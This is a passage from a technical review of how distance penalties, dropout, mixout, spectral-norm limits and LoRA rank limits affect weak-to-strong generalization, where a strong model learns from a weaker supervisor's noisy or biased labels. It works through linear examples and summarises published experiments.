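| 0.5 of the true vector | 0.25 | 2 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 of the true vector | 0.04 | 12.5 | 0.037 |
| 0.95 of the true vector | 0.0025 | 200 | 0.0025 |

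A developer choosing λ would therefore need to know how wrong both the supervisor and the pretrained student are. When the pretrained student is already good, the penalty helps mostly by keeping training from damaging it, and the labels add little.

PGR can hide how much of the student's accuracy came from pretraining. A start at 0.8 of the true vector points in exactly the right direction, so it would already get every yes/no question right. Suppose instead that the start's error has the same squared length, 0.04, but is orthogonal to both the true vector and e. All the squared errors stay the same. With Gaussian inputs, the supervisor gets 80.4% of yes/no questions right, the untouched pretrained model 93.7%, and the student at the best λ 93.9%. The student's PGR is 0.69, but the pretrained model would have scored 0.68 without any weak labels. Real pretrained models are often worse starts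 than this, since they may represent the answer internally without yet producing it as output. Still, a distance penalty that raises PGR may only be preserving what the student already had.

The formula also assumes that the student and the supervisor make unrelated mistakes. If both learned the same misconception from similar pretraining data, averaging them can't cancel it.

Moving the penalty's centre from zero to the pretrained weights doesn't change how strongly it filters each direction. Along a direction of variance $s$, the student moves the fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the way from its starting point to the supervisor, so it still learns most of any mistake the supervisor makes in a high-variance direction.

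### The projection argument

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) gave a geometric argument, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that seems to favour restricting the student. Write S for the set of functions the student is allowed to learn, and suppose that training finds the member of S closest to the supervisor, measured by average squared difference in predictions. If S is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and also contains the true function, then

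$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{student–supervisor disagreement}$$

where all three are average squared differences. A student that can't fully match its supervisor is better than the supervisor by at least the amount of the mismatch.

The proof uses a triangle with the truth, the student and the supervisor at its corners. The angle at the student can't be less than 90 degrees. If it were, moving the student slightly toward the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor, and it would stay inside S because S is convex. That is impossible because the student is already the member of S closest to the supervisor. Since the angle is at least 90 degrees, the squared length of the side from truth to supervisor is at least the sum of the other two squared lengths, and rearranging this gives the inequality.

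A ball around the pretrained weights seems a natural choice for S, and it is convex in a linear model. In the example where the pretrained weights are 0.8 times the true vector, a ball of radius 0.2 just reaches the true vector. The student then disagrees with its supervisor by 0.286, so the argument guarantees an error of at most 0.5 − 0.286 = 0.214. The actual error is 0.058. Both numbers are well below the supervisor's error of 0.5, but the pretrained model had an error of only 0.04 before it was trained on the supervisor's labels. The guarantee covers only improvement over the supervisor, so the student can still end up worse than the pretrained model.

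The best ball in this example has a radius of 0.054 and doesn't contain the truth. Enlarging it to include the truth, as the argument requires, makes the student worse. But shrinking it too far breaks the inequality. For example, with a radius of zero, the student never moves and disagrees with its supervisor by 0.54, and the formula would give it an error of −0.04.

Deep networks can also violate the convexity condition. A ball of weights is convex, but the set of functions those weights compute may not be. For example, suppose a network has a single unit that outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise. With one weight, it outputs x for positive x, and with another, it outputs −x for negative x. The average of these two functions is half the absolute value of x, which no single unit can compute. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization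 via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that classifiers usually violate the condition anyway, because the softmax step that turns outputs into probabilities makes the set of functions non-convex.

The two conditions also conflict. In a small enough ball, a wide network's output changes almost linearly with its weights, so its functions form a nearly convex set. Enlarging the ball makes the set more likely to include the truth but less likely to be convex. Both conditions are easiest to meet when the student trains only a linear output layer on top of frozen pretrained layers and the task is regression with squared loss. Even then, the truth has to be a linear function of the pretrained features.

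Xu and colleagues drop both conditions, at the cost of an extra error term. They average over the randomness in training, including the different supervisors that could have come out of it. For squared loss, the extra term is

$$2\sqrt{\text{student's error}}\;\times\;\sqrt{\text{student's squared distance from the average supervisor}}$$

The "average supervisor" is the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. If the student matches it exactly, the extra term is zero, and the student's advantage equals the variance of the supervisors around their average. By this argument, the student improves only on mistakes that vary from one supervisor to another. It keeps the mistakes that every such supervisor makes, because those are part of the average.

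Their worked example, ridge regression with a very wide student, also needs some caution. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by $B(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is the variance of the supervisors' predictions and $\gamma$ is the number of training examples per input dimension, which is below 1. But in this example, whatever the supervisors have in common shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, so a model that ignored the labels and always predicted zero would reduce the error by the full $B$.

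In their experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen models classifying product reviews, the bias part of the student's loss, which remains after averaging over training runs, was much larger than the variance part. If that is typical, this argument applies to the smaller part of the loss.

### Experiments with noisy labels

The best direct evidence for distance penalties comes from older work on image classifiers, mostly trained on labels that the researchers corrupted at random. In *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, Hu, Li and Yu (2019) penalized distance from a random starting point rather than a pretrained one. They proved that this amounts to kernel ridge regression for a sufficiently wide network. While the weights stay close to where they started, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output with respect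 to each weight. An L2 penalty on the changes in the weights is then ridge regression on those features, so the same filter applies, with variances measured in the gradient features rather than the raw inputs.

Their guarantee for yes/no tasks assumes that each label is flipped with the same probability p, below one half. Training adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$ to the squared loss on n examples. Leaving out terms that vanish as n grows, the share of wrong answers on new inputs is at most

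$$\frac{\lambda+O(1)}{2}\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{n}} \;+\; \frac{1}{1-2p}\,O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt p}{\lambda}\right)$$

The vector y lists the true labels, and the matrix K records how similar the network's gradient features are for each pair of training inputs. The first term is the error caused by the penalty restricting the network. It is small if inputs with similar gradient features usually have the same true label. The second term is the error caused by wrong labels, which a stronger penalty reduces. If λ grows slowly with n and the task is simple enough in this sense, both terms go to zero, and the network learns the task despite the noise.

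A weak supervisor's errors violate the assumption behind this bound. A more general version for numerical labels allows the noise to depend on the input, but the noise must still average to zero at every input, and systematic errors do not.

Hu and colleagues tested the penalty on two binary image classification tasks, telling handwritten fives from eights and aeroplanes from cars. With randomly flipped labels, it gave much lower test error than plain training and about the same error as early stopping. The weights also moved further when more labels were wrong, which supports the premise that fitting wrong labels takes extra movement, at least when the errors are random. Their larger gains on ten-class image data came from a second method, which gives each training example its own adjustable offset to absorb label noise. The two methods are equivalent in very wide networks, but Hu and colleagues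 doubt that this equivalence held for the network in that experiment, so those gains are little evidence about the distance penalty.

Li and Zhang started from pretrained networks, which is closer to the weak-to-strong setting. They first compared penalties on clean labels, using seven image datasets and a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet. Average accuracy was 84.1% with L2-SP, 82.4% with weight decay and 81.9% with early stopping alone. Nearly all of L2-SP's advantage over weight decay came from two datasets, Stanford Dogs (6 points) and Caltech-256 (4.5 points). L2-SP did slightly worse than weight decay on aircraft photographs. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so the network had probably already learned to recognise the breeds. This fits the linear example, where staying close to the starting weights helps most when those weights are good.

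For noisy labels, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. In four settings they replaced a share of the training labels with random ones. In a fifth, the labels were the predictions of another network, which was wrong on about 25% of the images. They combined the layer-wise balls with "self-labelling", which replaces a label when the student confidently disagrees with it and gives less weight to examples the student fits badly. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three runs:

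| Wrong training labels | Early stopping only | Balls only | Self-labelling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 65.0% | 70.2% | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| 40%, random | 57.5% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| 60%, random | 44.6% | 54.2% | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| 80%, random | 27.1% | 32.5% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
| 25%, predicted by another network | 67.5% | 69.1% | 69.4% | 70.1% |

The balls alone added 5 to 10 points over early stopping when the label errors were random, but only 1.6 points when the errors came from another network, which makes them much more like a weak supervisor's. Part of the difference is that the network's errors did less harm, so there was less to repair. The comparison also isn't a full weak-to-strong test, because the other network's labels were right on about 75% of the training images and no student reached 75% on the test images.

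Adding the balls to self-labelling gained only 0.3 to 0.7 points. The two methods overlap, presumably because both stop the student from fitting labels it would otherwise contradict. Self-labelling can also target individual labels, whereas a ball limits all changes in the weights.

The relative benefits of the two methods were different for a vision transformer, a more capable network pretrained on more images. With 80% of labels wrong, the distance limit alone raised accuracy from 32.1% to 63.0%, while self-labelling alone raised it to 41.7%. The gain of about 31 points is by far the paper's largest from a distance limit alone. It suggests that distance limits may become more useful as pretrained models improve, at least when most labels are wrong. With 40% wrong, the limit raised accuracy from 75.9% to 82.7%, about as much as it had added alone for the ResNet-18. But Li and Zhang tested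 the transformer only with random label errors.

The benefit also varied between datasets. On photographs of birds and flowers with random label errors, a simpler version with the same radius for every layer raised accuracy by only about 0.3 to 2 points. Li and Zhang's only experiments on text used a small three-layer network. With 40% of labels wrong, the simpler version gained 0.5 to 2.7 points on four datasets, but on the fifth its accuracy dropped from 90.8% to 72.1%. That may be a misprint, because the figure highlighted as the best result in the table is similarly low.

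Li and Zhang corrupted only the training labels and chose the radii on a separate validation set, so they apparently tuned the limit against true labels, which a weak-to-strong developer would lack.

Their theory doesn't remove that need. They prove that the gap between training and test loss has an upper bound that grows with the radii, which is a reason to keep the balls small. But the bound applies to test loss on labels of the same kind as the training labels, so for a student trained on weak labels, it guarantees only that the student will predict its supervisor's labels about as well on new inputs as on the training inputs.

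### What the starting point contributes

How well a distance penalty works depends on how good the pretrained weights are. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a student's success comes from this starting point. In the paper's mathematical model, the correct output depends only on the input's projection onto one unknown direction, $v_*$. The supervisor uses a somewhat wrong direction. Pretraining starts the student at the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary most, and fine-tuning on weak labels then adjusts it.

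Without pretraining, the student fails even with true labels. It starts in a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the true one. For the difficult tasks considered, which have no overall linear or quadratic trend, training on a number of examples proportional to the dimension makes essentially no progress.

Near the truth, the situation is better. Let r be the student's distance from $v_*$, φ (phi) a limit on how much the supervisor's bias can change the average gradient, and μ (mu) the curvature of the true loss. Yao and colleagues prove that within a certain region around $v_*$, the pull toward the truth is at least

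$$\mu r^2 - \varphi r$$

This is positive as long as r is greater than φ/μ. Closer in than that, the supervisor's bias can cancel the pull or reverse it. Their bound on the student's final squared distance from the truth accordingly has a floor of

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\varphi^2}{\mu^2}$$

where δ sets the step size and G measures the noise in individual gradients. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but neither smaller steps nor more weak labels reduce the second.

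The theorem guarantees that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor only when it was already closer after pretraining. The supervisor fits its own labels perfectly, so the gradient at its position is zero. If the supervisor is inside the region, the inequality above implies that its distance from the truth is at most φ/μ. The student's floor is then at least twice the supervisor's squared distance, so the bound can't establish that the student is better. If the supervisor is outside the region, the student was already closer to the truth before fine-tuning because it started inside. The theorem does show that training on the biased labels won't move such a student out of the region.

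For three common types of network unit, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, although in simulations the useful region reached about 50 degrees. In one simulation, students that started well aligned with the truth quickly overtook their supervisor, plateaued, and then slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's level over 2,000 steps. A student that started badly aligned never overtook the supervisor.

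Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned students from hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of two open language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models of about 1 billion parameters from the same families, and the tasks were to judge which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest checkpoints did not beat their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints did, but their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy was explained by how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the checkpoint. This is partly expected because the students were themselves linear classifiers trained on the same frozen features.

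Freezing the pretrained layers is equivalent to putting an infinite distance penalty on them and no penalty on the new output layer. These students beat their supervisors without changing any pretrained weights, so a student can gain a good deal from its starting point alone. The experiments didn't include students whose pretrained layers could change slightly, so they don't show whether a finite penalty would have done better than freezing.

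## Dropout: training with random parts switched off

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at every training step, so the network has to fit the labels with what remains. It adds no penalty term to the loss, but in a linear model it has the same effect, on average, as a penalty on the weights, though a different one from weight decay. Dropout is good at slowing the memorisation of scattered wrong labels. It does much less against a mistake that many of the student's features can express, and a weak supervisor's systematic errors may well be of this kind.

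### The algorithm

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced the method. In the form most software now uses, a training step with drop rate p works like this:

1. For each example, set the output of each unit in the chosen layers to zero with probability p.
2. Divide the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − p.
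3. Compute the loss of this thinned-out network and update the weights.
4. Choose a new random set of units for the next step.

After training, the full network makes predictions without dropping or rescaling anything. The division in step 2 keeps each unit's average output the same in training and in use. At p = 0.5, a unit whose output is 2 passes on 0 half the time and 4 the other half during training. Hinton and colleagues did not rescale the outputs during training, and instead halved the weights leaving each unit at test time.

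Dropout's inventors wanted to prevent co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with several specific others. Because dropout often switches off those other units, each unit has to learn something that helps by itself. The inventors also saw dropout as a way to average many networks with little computation, since each step trains a different thinned-out network and all of them share weights.

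Dropout also helped when Hinton and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network to recognise handwritten digits, reducing its errors on 10,000 test images from 118 to 92. They used a small learning rate to avoid losing the features from pretraining.

### The equivalent penalty

A linear student predicts $\sum_j w_j x_j$. With dropout on its input features, each term gets a random multiplier $m_j$, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The multiplier has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). The average squared error on an example with label y is the ordinary squared error plus the variance that dropout adds to the prediction:

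$$\mathbb{E}\Big(y-\sum_j m_j w_j x_j\Big)^2 = \Big(y-\sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

Write $s_j$ for the average of $x_j^2$ over the training data, which is called the feature's second moment. Averaged over all examples, the added term is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j s_j\, w_j^2$$

The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at a drop rate of 0.1 and 1 at a drop rate of 0.5. Weight decay penalizes all weights of the same size equally, while dropout penalizes a weight more if its feature usually has large values.

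This removes the effect that made weight decay useful in the earlier linear examples. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the student ends up with

$$w_s = (1-p)\,w_t$$

Dropout shrinks every weight by the same fraction, whatever the variance of its feature. In the example with one true feature and 50 spurious low-variance ones, weight decay reduces the squared error from 0.5 to about 0.012. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 reduces it only to 0.415, and no dropout rate reduces it below 0.333. As with any uniform shrinkage, the student's PGR in accuracy is 0.

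An unequal penalty can help if it is lighter on the directions that carry the truth, as in the second model of Moniri and Hassani. But dropout sets its weighting from the inputs alone. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that the penalty doesn't depend on the labels in logistic regression either, so it is the same whether the labels are right or wrong. With $q_i$ for the predicted probability of "yes" on example i, it is approximately

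$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\sum_j q_i(1-q_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2$$

A feature adds to this sum only on examples where it is present, and adds little if the prediction there is confident. Dropout therefore penalizes rare but highly predictive features only lightly. Wager and colleagues simulated a task with 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless ones that were always present. On test examples with at least one useful feature, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty.

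That leniency can help or hurt a strong student. Dropout lets the student learn from a rare word that reliably indicates the right answer, but it also lets the student learn the supervisor's mistake if the supervisor gets every question containing that word wrong.

### Why scattered wrong labels are hard to memorise

To fit one wrong label without changing its other answers, a network needs a response specific to that example. Suppose this response requires ten particular units at once. At a drop rate of 0.5, all ten are present in only one training pass out of 1,024 on average, so the network learns the exception slowly. At a rate of 0.1, all ten are present in 35% of passes, so dropout slows this learning much less. Thousands of examples reinforce the features behind the correct labels, so missing some of those features in any one pass matters less.

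In the classic experiment on dropout and memorisation, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained small image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, once with the real labels and once with entirely random ones. They tested several regularizers at a range of strengths, including weight decay, random noise, and dropout at rates from 0 to 0.9. For each one, they compared how well the network fitted the random labels with its accuracy on new images after training on the real labels. Dropout was the best at hindering memorisation without reducing accuracy on the real task, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs. The paper shows this in graphs, without exact figures.

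A strong student learns from a mixture of right and wrong labels, but no network in that comparison did. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures in a separate experiment, corrupting 20% to 80% of the training data, but they did not compare regularizers in it. With corrupted labels, accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell.

They also claim only that dropout slows memorisation. With enough training, a network can still memorise everything. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that image networks fitted random labels even with a dropout rate of 0.5 on their fully connected layers.

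Memorisation in language models may also be spread out rather than confined to a few specialised units. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models trained on arithmetic and two-step reasoning problems, some with wrong answers. The models still computed the correct intermediate results when they gave a memorised wrong answer, and the memorisation was spread over many inputs and intermediate results. In the arithmetic task, it worked by slightly shifting existing patterns of activity. If memorisation of this kind is common, dropping some units would interfere with it less than the ten-unit example suggests.

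### Systematic errors and redundant features

The argument about missing partners is weaker for the supervisor's systematic errors, because the student can learn them without relying on a fragile combination of units. For example, a supervisor might prefer longer answers, and a large pretrained model probably represents length in many units. If dropout removes half of them, the rest still encode length.

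The linear model shows how much this matters. Suppose k features are exact copies of each other and the supervisor's predictions depend on what they have in common. The student can spread the weight evenly over the copies, which divides the penalty by k. It then learns the fraction

$$\frac{k}{k+\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

of the supervisor's dependence on that pattern:

| Features carrying the pattern | Share learned at p = 0.1 | Share learned at p = 0.5 |
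|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99% |

So when features are correlated, dropout does filter them, favouring redundant ones. This is useful if the strong model represents the task more redundantly than the supervisor's mistakes, which seems plausible for odd, isolated mistakes but much less plausible for a bias towards length, confident tone or familiar wording.

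Fine-tuned image generators show some evidence of this redundancy. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) applied dropout during image generation to what the models had learned in fine-tuning. Even at a rate of 0.9, the learned subject was recognisable, though image quality was noticeably worse.

Averaging over thinned-out networks doesn't solve the problem either, because they can all learn the same bias from the same labels.

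### Dropout on a pretrained model, and mixout

Engineers apply dropout in several places in a transformer, the standard language-model architecture. Attention dropout zeroes some of the weights that determine how much each token draws on other tokens. Residual dropout zeroes part of what each block adds to the model's running representation of the text. The rates are usually low. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, tried 0.02 and 0.05 in a one-billion-parameter model.

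For a pretrained student, this kind of dropout has the same drawback as weight decay, since its equivalent penalty pulls the weights towards zero. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) tested this in *Mixout* by pretraining a small network on one set of handwritten digits and fine-tuning it on another. Higher dropout rates left the weights further from their pretrained values.

Their alternative, mixout, replaces the weights leaving a randomly chosen unit with their pretrained values instead of removing them. After rescaling, the weight in use at a given step is

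$$w_{0,j} + m_j\,(w_j - w_{0,j})$$

where $w_0$ holds the pretrained weights and $m_j$ is the same random multiplier as before. Mixout is thus dropout applied to the change in the weights. In the linear model, its penalty is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j s_j\,(w_j-w_{0,j})^2$$

which is a distance penalty weighted by each feature's second moment. For deep networks, Lee and colleagues prove only a lower bound of this type, and only for strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), which a deep network's loss generally isn't.

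They fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters, on four small datasets with true labels, 20 times per setting. The table shows the average score, with the best of the 20 runs in brackets:

| Task | Dropout 0.1 and weight decay | Distance penalty, λ = 0.07 | Mixout 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text imply another? | 56.5 (73.6) | 57.0 (70.4) | 64.0 (74.0) |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.4 (90.4) | 85.8 (91.0) | 89.0 (90.7) |
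| Is a sentence grammatical? | 38.8 (63.3) | 48.1 (63.9) | 57.9 (63.8) |
| How similar are two sentences? | 82.4 (90.3) | 89.6 (90.3) | 89.4 (90.3) |

Mixout raised average scores by 6 to 19 points over the usual combination of dropout and weight decay, but improved the best runs by at most half a point. Most of the benefit came from preventing failed runs. On the grammar task, seven of the 20 runs with the usual combination ended at chance level, compared with one run using mixout at a rate of 0.7. On a larger dataset, where training was already stable, mixout with a weak distance penalty scored 93.5 and the usual combination scored 93.4. These experiments did not test whether mixout protects a student from wrong labels.

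### Dropout on LoRA adapters

Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small added matrix, the adapter, next to each chosen weight matrix. LoRA dropout usually zeroes some of the adapter's inputs and leaves the frozen weights' inputs intact, so it affects only the change from the pretrained model. In a linear model, this gives it the same penalty as mixout.

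This penalty is weak at the usual dropout rates. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) cites Dettmers and colleagues, who recommend a rate of 0.1 for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and 0.05 for models with 33 to 65 billion. In the linear model with uncorrelated features, those rates shrink the learned change by 10% and 5%. The shrinkage is smaller if the features are redundant.

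*LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024) proposes a stronger version that drops units on both the input and output sides of the adapter. Each entry of the weight change is then zero with probability 2p − p², which is 19% at p = 0.1 and 75% at p = 0.5. According to the paper's theory, too little dropout does not prevent overfitting, and too much stops the adapter from learning the task.

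Results differ on which dropout rate works best. In *FedLoDrop* (2025), which spreads LoRA training over many devices, accuracy rose with the dropout rate and then fell, with the average score on a set of language tasks starting to decline at 0.3. *asLLR* (2025), an industrial study that ranks sales leads, found roughly the reverse, with low and high rates doing better than those in between, and recommends 0.5. Neither study used labels from a weaker model.

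### Short training runs and noisy labels

Dropout has become rarer as language models have grown. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the usual rate from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT and GPT-2, while the reports on more recent open models such as LLaMA don't mention dropout. They pretrained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters for a single epoch, with and without dropout. The models without it did better on every measure of ability, and using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made them worse. They always used dropout when fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether it helps at that stage.

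Dropout becomes useful when training repeats the same data many times. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small dense models could train on the same data about eight times with little damage. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, began to degrade at four repetitions. Dropout reduced this overfitting, and with a high enough rate the mixture-of-experts models outperformed dense ones even at 64 repetitions.

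*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of noise, which randomly varies how the training text is split into tokens. The noise made the models worse after one and four epochs and better after eight and sixteen.

Weak-to-strong training usually lasts one epoch or a few, so it repeats examples much less than the training runs in which these studies found dropout worthwhile. But the studies all concern pretraining, and a large model fine-tuned on a small dataset may overfit sooner. Preventing overfitting to repeated examples also wouldn't address the decline that Burns and colleagues saw within a single epoch of reward modelling.

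Random label errors may do too little harm in fine-tuning for dropout to help much, unless there are many of them. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels in a sentiment task lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 91.3% to 90.7%, while flipping 40% lowered it to 75.5%. The accuracy of Qwen2, a model with half a billion parameters, fell further, from 94.4% to 90.7% and then 57.7%. The study didn't vary dropout. It cites Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT withstood artificial label noise but did substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the input. A weak supervisor's errors are closer to these realistic ones, which dropout is less suited to handling.

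The early trial by Burns and colleagues appears to be the only published experiment that isolates the effect of dropout on PGR. Mixout and LoRA dropout seem untested in this setting, although both should preserve the student's pretrained abilities better than ordinary dropout.

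## Limits on the spectral norm and rank of weight changes

A distance penalty limits the overall size of a weight change. A spectral limit restricts how strongly the change can act in any one direction, and a rank limit restricts how many independent directions it can have. Rank limits are already common because LoRA imposes one to save memory. Both limits can make it harder for the strong model to fit the supervisor's scattered errors, but the model can still learn a simple systematic mistake under either one.

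### Three limits on one weight change

Multiplying a vector by a weight matrix stretches it more in some directions than in others. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that stay perpendicular after the multiplication, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The Frobenius norm, which the distance penalty uses, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

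Take the weight change

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 3 and 1, so its spectral norm is 3, its Frobenius norm is about 3.16 and its rank is 2. The table shows the nearest change that each limit allows:

| Limit | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm at most 2.11 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Spectral norm at most 2 | 2 | 1 |
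| Rank at most 1 | 3 | 0 |

The best limit depends on which direction carries the supervisor's error. If the larger direction carries the task and the smaller one carries the error, the rank limit removes the error and leaves the task intact, while the spectral limit only weakens the task. If the larger direction instead carries a systematic error, such as a preference for long answers, and the smaller one carries a finer part of the task, the rank limit keeps only the error and the spectral limit does best.

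### The spectral penalty

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, proposed a penalty on the spectral norm σ of each layer's weights:

$$\text{loss on the labels} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\sigma(W_\ell)^2$$

They argue that weight decay may discard useful information about the input because it shrinks every singular value. Their penalty acts only on the largest singular value in each layer. The penalty's gradient is $\lambda\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, where $v_1$ is the input direction that the layer stretches most and $u_1$ is the direction of the result.

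Computing these quantities exactly at every training step would be slow, so Yoshida and Miyato estimate them by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v.
2. Multiply v by W, then by the transpose of W, and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Repeat step 2. The vector turns toward $v_1$, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm.

For the example matrix, each round multiplies the part of v along the first direction by 9 and the part along the second by 1. If v starts with equal parts of both, the estimate is 2.24 before any rounds, 2.98 after one and 2.9998 after two. In Yoshida and Miyato's experiments, one round per training step was enough. They reused v from the previous step, and the weights change little between steps.

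The penalty is meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Many networks are linear in pieces, so near any given input they act as a single matrix, the product of the layers' matrices with some units switched off. A small change ξ in the input therefore changes the output by at most

$$\sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_L)\,\lVert \xi\rVert$$

Low sensitivity makes isolated errors hard to memorise. If two inputs are 0.1 apart, a network needs a sensitivity of at least 20 to output +1 for one and −1 for the other. Below that, it can't fit a wrong label surrounded by very similar, correctly labelled examples. But it can easily learn that longer answers are better, because that rule gives similar inputs similar labels.

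The bound is very loose, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose the example matrix is followed by a layer that stretches the first direction by 1 and the second by 3. The product of the two norms is 9, but together the layers stretch every vector by 3. For 20 such pairs in a row, the bound is about 3.5 billion times too large. The bound also doesn't apply directly to transformers, whose attention layers multiply quantities computed from the input by one another.

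*Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (Ju, Li and Zhang, 2022) calculated six earlier bounds on the gap between training and test loss, several of which multiply layer norms together. For an image network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the results ranged from 1.6 million to about 10⁶⁹, so they don't help in choosing a penalty strength.

Yoshida and Miyato tested their penalty on standard image datasets, without adding wrong labels. With small training batches, it beat weight decay in two of four comparisons and lost in the other two. With batches of 4,096 images, it beat weight decay in all four, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. For a pretrained student, it would make more sense to penalize the spectral norm of the change from the pretrained weights, just as a distance penalty penalizes the Frobenius norm of that change.

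No published experiment appears to have measured how a spectral penalty affects PGR on a weak-to-strong benchmark. The nearest work, *Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training For Knowledge Distillation* (2022), is on ordinary distillation and penalizes the sensitivity of the teacher, not the student. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) offers a "spectral" theory of weak-to-strong training, but uses the term for how the data's variance is spread over directions.

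### LoRA limits rank but not size

The adapter that LoRA adds to a frozen pretrained matrix W is a scaled product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The weight change BA can't have a rank above r, because B has r columns and A has r rows. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, setting r to 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Limiting the rank of the change doesn't limit its size. Multiplying B by 1,000 makes the change 1,000 times larger at the same rank. In practice, the size depends on the learning rate, the length of training, the initial values of A and B, and the multiplier α/r.

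A developer who changes the rank may therefore need to change the learning rate too. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derived how the best learning rate depends on rank when A starts with random values and B starts at zero, as is usual. If the multiplier is fixed, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves it. If the multiplier is proportional to 1/r, the best rate is about the same at every rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains the second result by noting that BA is a sum of r rank-one terms whose first updates are equal on average, and that dividing by r turns this sum into an average.

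Experiments roughly agree with both rules. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) used a fixed multiplier of 2. On a mathematics dataset, the best learning rate for Adam fell by a factor of 14, from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512. The square-root rule predicts a factor of 16. Thinking Machines used a multiplier of 32/r and found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of 2 between ranks 4 and 512.

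The best learning rate for LoRA was also about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, people often keep the lower rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) says LoRA needs a higher rate because α is set too small. An experiment that uses one learning rate for every run can confound the effect of rank with the effect of training too little or too much.

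When Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. Lower-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

Weak labels are unlikely to exhaust that capacity. In one of Thinking Machines' reinforcement-learning experiments, the training signal contained at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. A set of 50,000 yes/no labels contains at most 50,000 bits, so the same adapter would have 60 parameters per label. This count is crude because a network can't use every parameter to store a label, but it suggests that even very low ranks leave plenty of room to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

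### Disputed examples under LoRA

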